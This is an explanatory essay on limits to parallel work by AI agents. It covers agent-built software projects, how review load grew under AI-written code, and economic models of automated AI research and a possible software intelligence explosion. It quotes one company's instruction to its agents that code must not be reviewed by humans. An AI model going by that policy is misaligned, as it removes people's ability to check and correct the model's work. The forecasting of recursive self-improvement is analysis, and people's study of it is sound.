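The compiler built a working Linux for three kinds of processor, but it reached a limit that more copies didn't remove. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several shortcomings but didn't fully succeed. The compiler's code runs less efficiently than what GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.

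### What the two builds had in common

Both projects began with an unusually exact description of success. Bun's original code showed what each new file should do. Because Bun's tests were in TypeScript, they didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in, and the copies could use them unchanged. The tests made more than a million individual checks on some platforms. Carlini had no code to translate, but compilers are a familiar kind of program with large public test suites, and he could use GCC to check what the tests couldn't.

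Tests here let a copy check whether it has succeeded without a person having to look, and the list of failures can be divided among the copies as separate tasks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding system, and warned that the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were faulty. For a new product or a scientific theory, somebody would first have to decide what should count as a pass.

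Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). According to Willison's summary, Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important, and he counts rewrites and translations among the tasks that suit AI best. Both builds were tasks of that kind. They are good evidence that many copies can do a divisible job quickly, but weak evidence about jobs that nobody has yet specified. Neither Sumner nor Carlini repeated his project with fewer copies, so nobody knows how much the last 32 or the last eight contributed.

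### Twice the code, the same readers

In ordinary companies, people still decide what to build and check much of what the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

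AI does not account for all of that. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave smaller, less certain estimates. The load on reviewers is easier to establish. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

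| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human attention grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the share with a written comment fell from 39 percent to a fifth, so the number with a comment grew to about 1.7 times its original level. If the company had kept that share at 39 percent, the same amount of commenting would have supported only 1.7 times the original number of pull requests. It got past this bottleneck by having people examine a smaller share of the work.

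The company may have lost little by this. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and wouldn't detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. Part of human review may also have been a formality.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects in AI research and development and found that, among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".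 It also describes an unresolved dispute between people who see review as the obstacle and people who want someone accountable at every step.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck later in the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers. Developers using every generation of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but made only 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions meant for users. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

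Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by saying that each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, and that one can hardly replace the other. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily it can, at 0.25. Suppose the two count equally at first, and human effort stays fixed while the other input grows x-fold. With that elasticity, the output of the stage is multiplied by

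(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the input raises output by 21 percent, and no increase, however large, can raise it by more than 26 percent.

The elasticity estimate depends on the model behind it being right, and the pattern has other possible explanations. A team that releases monthly may put three times as much into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Developers may also write more code for private use or experiments. And people have limited time for new apps, so flat total use doesn't show that reviewers held anything back.

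### Does human effort have to grow with the work?

Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a general argument that the human share won't fade away by itself. Liang treats a task as E small decisions. A fraction ν of them is novel, in the sense that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify those. The person also has to check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, each at a certain cost per decision. Adding up the four costs gives

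human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Better agents reduce the terms in the brackets, but as long as any of them stays above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions were novel, and specifying each novel decision took one unit of human effort. A weaker agent left 0.84 units of human effort per decision, and a stronger one left 0.36. Effort grew in proportion to the task in both cases, but the simulations guarantee this result because they assume it, and Liang admits that this part of the model is bookkeeping.

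The model's assumptions can fail in several ways. One high-level decision can settle thousands of small ones, as Sumner's translation guide did for 1,448 files. Automated tests can replace checking by eye. An agent that learned its user's preferences during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions, and Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail. For routine work that a machine can check, Liang expects human effort to stay roughly constant regardless of the task's size. The Bun port comes close to this, though one engineer still spent most of 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. Frontier research is the opposite case because it involves many novel decisions and few automatic checks.

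Human effort can grow with the size of a task without being serial, because several people can review different parts of a program at once. Liang therefore goes too far in calling the human part serial and comparing it with the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. Suppose the 10,000-hour project needs one hour of human review for every 20 hours of work, or 500 hours in total. With one reviewer, the project takes at least 500 hours, even though 1,000 fast copies could do everything else in 114. Ten reviewers would need 50 hours each and could do much of it while the copies wait for builds, provided that they can judge the parts separately and don't have to spend their time agreeing about the whole.

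## Parallel limits in forecasts of automated AI research

If AI systems took over AI research completely, copies of them would also review the work, and human review would no longer delay progress. To estimate how much faster AI would then improve, many forecasters adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Their estimates depend heavily on one exponent in the model.

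### A thousand times the researchers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's model to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

R^λ / A^β

The exponent β makes progress slow as A rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast, and if it is 0.3, only about 8 times. Duplicated work and coordination lower λ.

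Past growth alone doesn't reveal λ. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the two rates equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1, but this would be true whether λ and β were both 1 or both 0.3. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, progress would become 1,000 times as fast under the first pair of values and 8 times as fast under the second.

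"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) sets λ to 1 in its main calculations. AI forecasters tend to choose lower values, based more on judgment than on direct measurement. The software records discussed earlier suggest a rough range. The table converts each result into a value of λ and applies it to a workforce a thousand times larger.

| Source | Result | Implied λ | Pace with 1,000 times the workers |
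|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's equation | Doubling the team shortens the schedule by 13% | 0.20 | 4 times |
| COCOMO II | A team 1.9 times as large shortens it by 25% | 0.45 | 22 times |
| COCOMO 1981 | A team 1.6 times as large shortens it by 25% | 0.58 | 56 times |
| Gote and colleagues, unadjusted | Doubling the team raises output by 58 to 74% | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95 to 250 times |

The last column shows that these records support few conclusions. They concern code rather than discoveries, and each value comes from enlarging a team by a factor of two or less. Using COCOMO to predict a 22-fold gain extrapolates far beyond its data.

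Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answer about doubling both would be the most useful for estimating λ. If managers expected 1.4 times as much progress from doubling both, λ would be about 0.5. A low answer about doubling only the researchers might just mean that the researchers would have too few chips for their experiments.

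### From the exponent to an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a related model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems do all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of these systems, and the copies improve the software further. They ask whether progress from this loop would speed up or die out.

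In their toy model, one copy of the AI writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish it in 1.5 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each one takes 75 percent as long as the last, and the calculation reaches infinite progress after eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits first. If each doubling needs three times as many papers instead, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

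Eth and Davidson summarize this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Jones's model r is λ/β, so researchers can estimate it from past growth without knowing λ. The research group Epoch estimated r for image recognition at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for other kinds of improvement and for the fixed stock of chips, Forethought gives a best guess of about 0.5 to 2, so progress may or may not accelerate.

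For a given r, λ affects how quickly progress accelerates but not whether it does. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Forethought's graph of possible futures leaves out the parallelization penalty, which amounts to setting λ to 1. The table shows the effect of lower values of λ if r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until the formula gives infinite progress |
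|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 87% | 7.7 |

A few months' difference could matter a lot to a government trying to respond, but none of these values prevents the explosion.

Forethought guesses that the first doubling will be slower than its graph shows. It expects full automation to cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two, making progress three to six times as fast, even though the AI copies might do as much thinking as millions of top researchers. If research effort rose a thousandfold, λ would have to be between 0.16 and 0.26 to give that result, though a chip shortage could account for part of the gap between effort and progress.

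The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, applies a parallelization penalty to coding labor. It combines the reduced labor with the computing power for experiments, then multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When a shortage of computing power holds up experiments, extra copies of an AI therefore add less and less, and would do so even if they could divide their work perfectly.

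### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell objects that a fixed λ puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many people could do a year's research in ten minutes. His own example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

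He argues that at any time a project can use only so much research effort. Parallelization technology, his name for the means of dividing, coordinating and joining work, can raise that limit. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates agents lets a project use more of them. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can use.

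Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and could use at most 5,000. If it replaces them with a million equally good copies and λ is 0.5, progress would be 32 times as fast without the ceiling. With the ceiling of 5,000, it would be only 2.2 times as fast, and the other 995,000 copies would add nothing until the laboratory found a better way to organize them.

Finding one is itself a research problem, so the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, which the following table illustrates with invented figures. In the table, the first doubling of the technology takes eight months. Each doubling doubles the research needed for the next one but quadruples the laboratory's research effort. The ceiling starts equal to the available effort, and λ is 1 below it.

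| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling | Months for successive doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The same explosion as with no ceiling |
| Threefold | 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 | A slower explosion |
| Twofold | 8, 8, 8, 8 | Steady exponential growth |

Even in the last case, automation may raise the growth rate once. But progress doesn't keep accelerating, however many copies the laboratory can run.

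Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the ceiling on parallel research has. If so, past growth is weak evidence of where that ceiling is. He also expects the ceiling to jump when AI copies replace people, because copies may be much easier to coordinate.

The factory example shows that a ceiling exists, but the ceiling affects a forecast only if a laboratory would reach it. A formula that fails at 2.8 billion times the workforce may still be a good approximation at a thousand times. Trammell doesn't claim to know where the limit lies, or that it would delay an explosion, but he says hardly anyone has studied it.

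To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Suppose groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents made 1, 3.2, 10 and 32 units of progress. That would fit a λ of 0.5 with no sign of a ceiling. If they made 1, 3.2, 4 and 4 units, the ceiling would lie between 10 and 100 agents. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the ceiling can move. The test should be short, because agents in a long one might run out of easy improvements, which would look like a parallel limit.

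The paper behind his article, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the history of NanoGPT improvements. If ten improvements each work without the other nine, ten teams could in principle have found them at the same time. If each helps only when the earlier ones are in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. This test could underestimate serial depth, since an improvement may work on its own even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier one.

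### The length of a training run

Trammell expects a ceiling partly because experiments have serial depth. In language model training, for example, the program takes a batch of text, calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts that text better, and updates them. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

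A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so training needs fewer updates. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the trade-off roughly follows

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of updates and E is the amount of text the program processes to reach a given quality. S_min is the fewest updates that would be enough with enormous batches, and E_min is the least text that would be enough with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text. With batches of size B, the number of updates is

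S = S_min + E_min/B

This has the same form as Brent's formula for sharing a job among processors. Larger batches shrink the second term, but the first stays.

Suppose S_min is 500,000 updates and E_min is 2 trillion tokens, so the critical batch size is 4 million tokens. Suppose also that each update takes two seconds and the developer adds chips in proportion to batch size.

| Batch in tokens | Chips | Updates | Days | Tokens processed |
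|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1 unit | 5,500,000 | 127 | 2.2 trillion |
| 4 million | 10 units | 1,000,000 | 23 | 4 trillion |
| 40 million | 100 units | 550,000 | 12.7 | 22 trillion |
| 400 million | 1,000 units | 505,000 | 11.7 | 202 trillion |

The first tenfold increase in chips saves more than 100 days, and the last saves one.

Later measurements suggest that longer runs can use more chips at once. In 2024 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training text and depends very little on model size. A run on 100 times as much text could then use batches ten times as large, but it would still need ten times as many sequential updates. In 2025 William Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size starts near zero and rises quickly early in training before leveling off. By starting with small batches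 and enlarging them, they trained a model with a billion weights using 43 percent fewer updates. Both groups worked with models far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

Laboratories also run many smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Experiments can run in parallel unless the design of one depends on the result of another.

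Forethought concludes that long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If every generation did the same, the whole series of runs would take three months.

Forethought says that runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat faster than the last, but that isn't quite enough. Runs of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 months keep getting shorter, but if the pattern continues they never take less than a month. The efficiency gains also have to shorten the chain of updates or speed up each one. An algorithm that needs a third as many chips for every update makes training cheaper, but the run takes just as long. Using the spare chips for larger batches wouldn't help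 much if the batches were already well above the critical size.

### Smarter researchers or more of them?

A laboratory can also use better algorithms to make each copy more capable. Some forecasters convert that improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, so that the same λ covers both. Suppose progress would be 50% faster if every researcher were one standard deviation more able, or if there were three times as many researchers. That implies a λ of 0.37. An improvement of six standard deviations would then make progress about 11 times as fast, and each improved researcher would count as 729 ordinary ones in the model.

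Critics of this method doubt that the conversion makes sense for minds much more capable than any person. Such a mind might make advances in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could make in that time. If it had read and understood the whole internet, it could also connect findings from fields that no human expert combines, and might find plenty of easy ideas that everyone else had missed. Data on how quickly human researchers use up easy ideas would then be a poor guide.

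The defense is that the conversion has to be accurate only for small improvements. A forecaster can measure how much a slightly better researcher speeds up the work and assume that each further step in ability speeds it up by the same proportion. The figure of 729 then represents six such steps, not a claim that 729 ordinary people could replace one very able researcher. It would be unrealistic to assume that extra literal copies help without limit, but the assumption may be reasonable if most of the "copies" in the calculation stand for greater ability.

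This defense works if the steps in ability are worth about the same, which nobody has tested beyond the human range. Within that range, researchers could compare the gap in productivity between the best researcher in a field and the tenth-best with the gap between good researchers and average ones. If the gaps widen near the top, the method probably underestimates what more capable AI systems would do.

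The defense also partly answers Trammell's argument, because his ceiling limits how many workers a project can use but not how smart they are. He agrees that smarter workers could also speed up automated research. But a company that used its chips to run a million copies of today's model would still face the ceiling.

### The pace of research in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it was running about 30,000 agents at once on its main research platform, but that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

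A parallel limit is only one of several possible causes of this. Another is that each agent may do much less than a person. Suppose 3,000 people work alongside the 30,000 agents. If each agent did as much as a person, the workforce would be 11 times as large, and a λ of 0.3 would make progress about twice as fast. At a twentieth of a person's output per agent, the workforce would be only 1.5 times as large, and progress couldn't double even with a λ of 1. The agents may also be waiting for chips or for people's decisions, or the remaining problems may be harder. Even without a doubling, a gain of 50 percent would be valuable.

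Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, progress would keep accelerating only if those 4.5 points at least doubled research effort. They put this threshold at about 15 percent more effort per point.

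Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

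The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. Using that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But if AI has made people only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold.

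Their estimate can't isolate the limit on parallel work either. It uses the ratio λ/β, which stays the same if researchers divide their work less effectively but easy ideas run out proportionally more slowly. And the 9 percent measures how much AI helps the staff, which depends on both what the agents can do and how many can work together. To separate those two factors, a company would have to give the same research problem to 3,000 agents and to 30,000, using the same model and enough chips that neither group had to wait for experiments.
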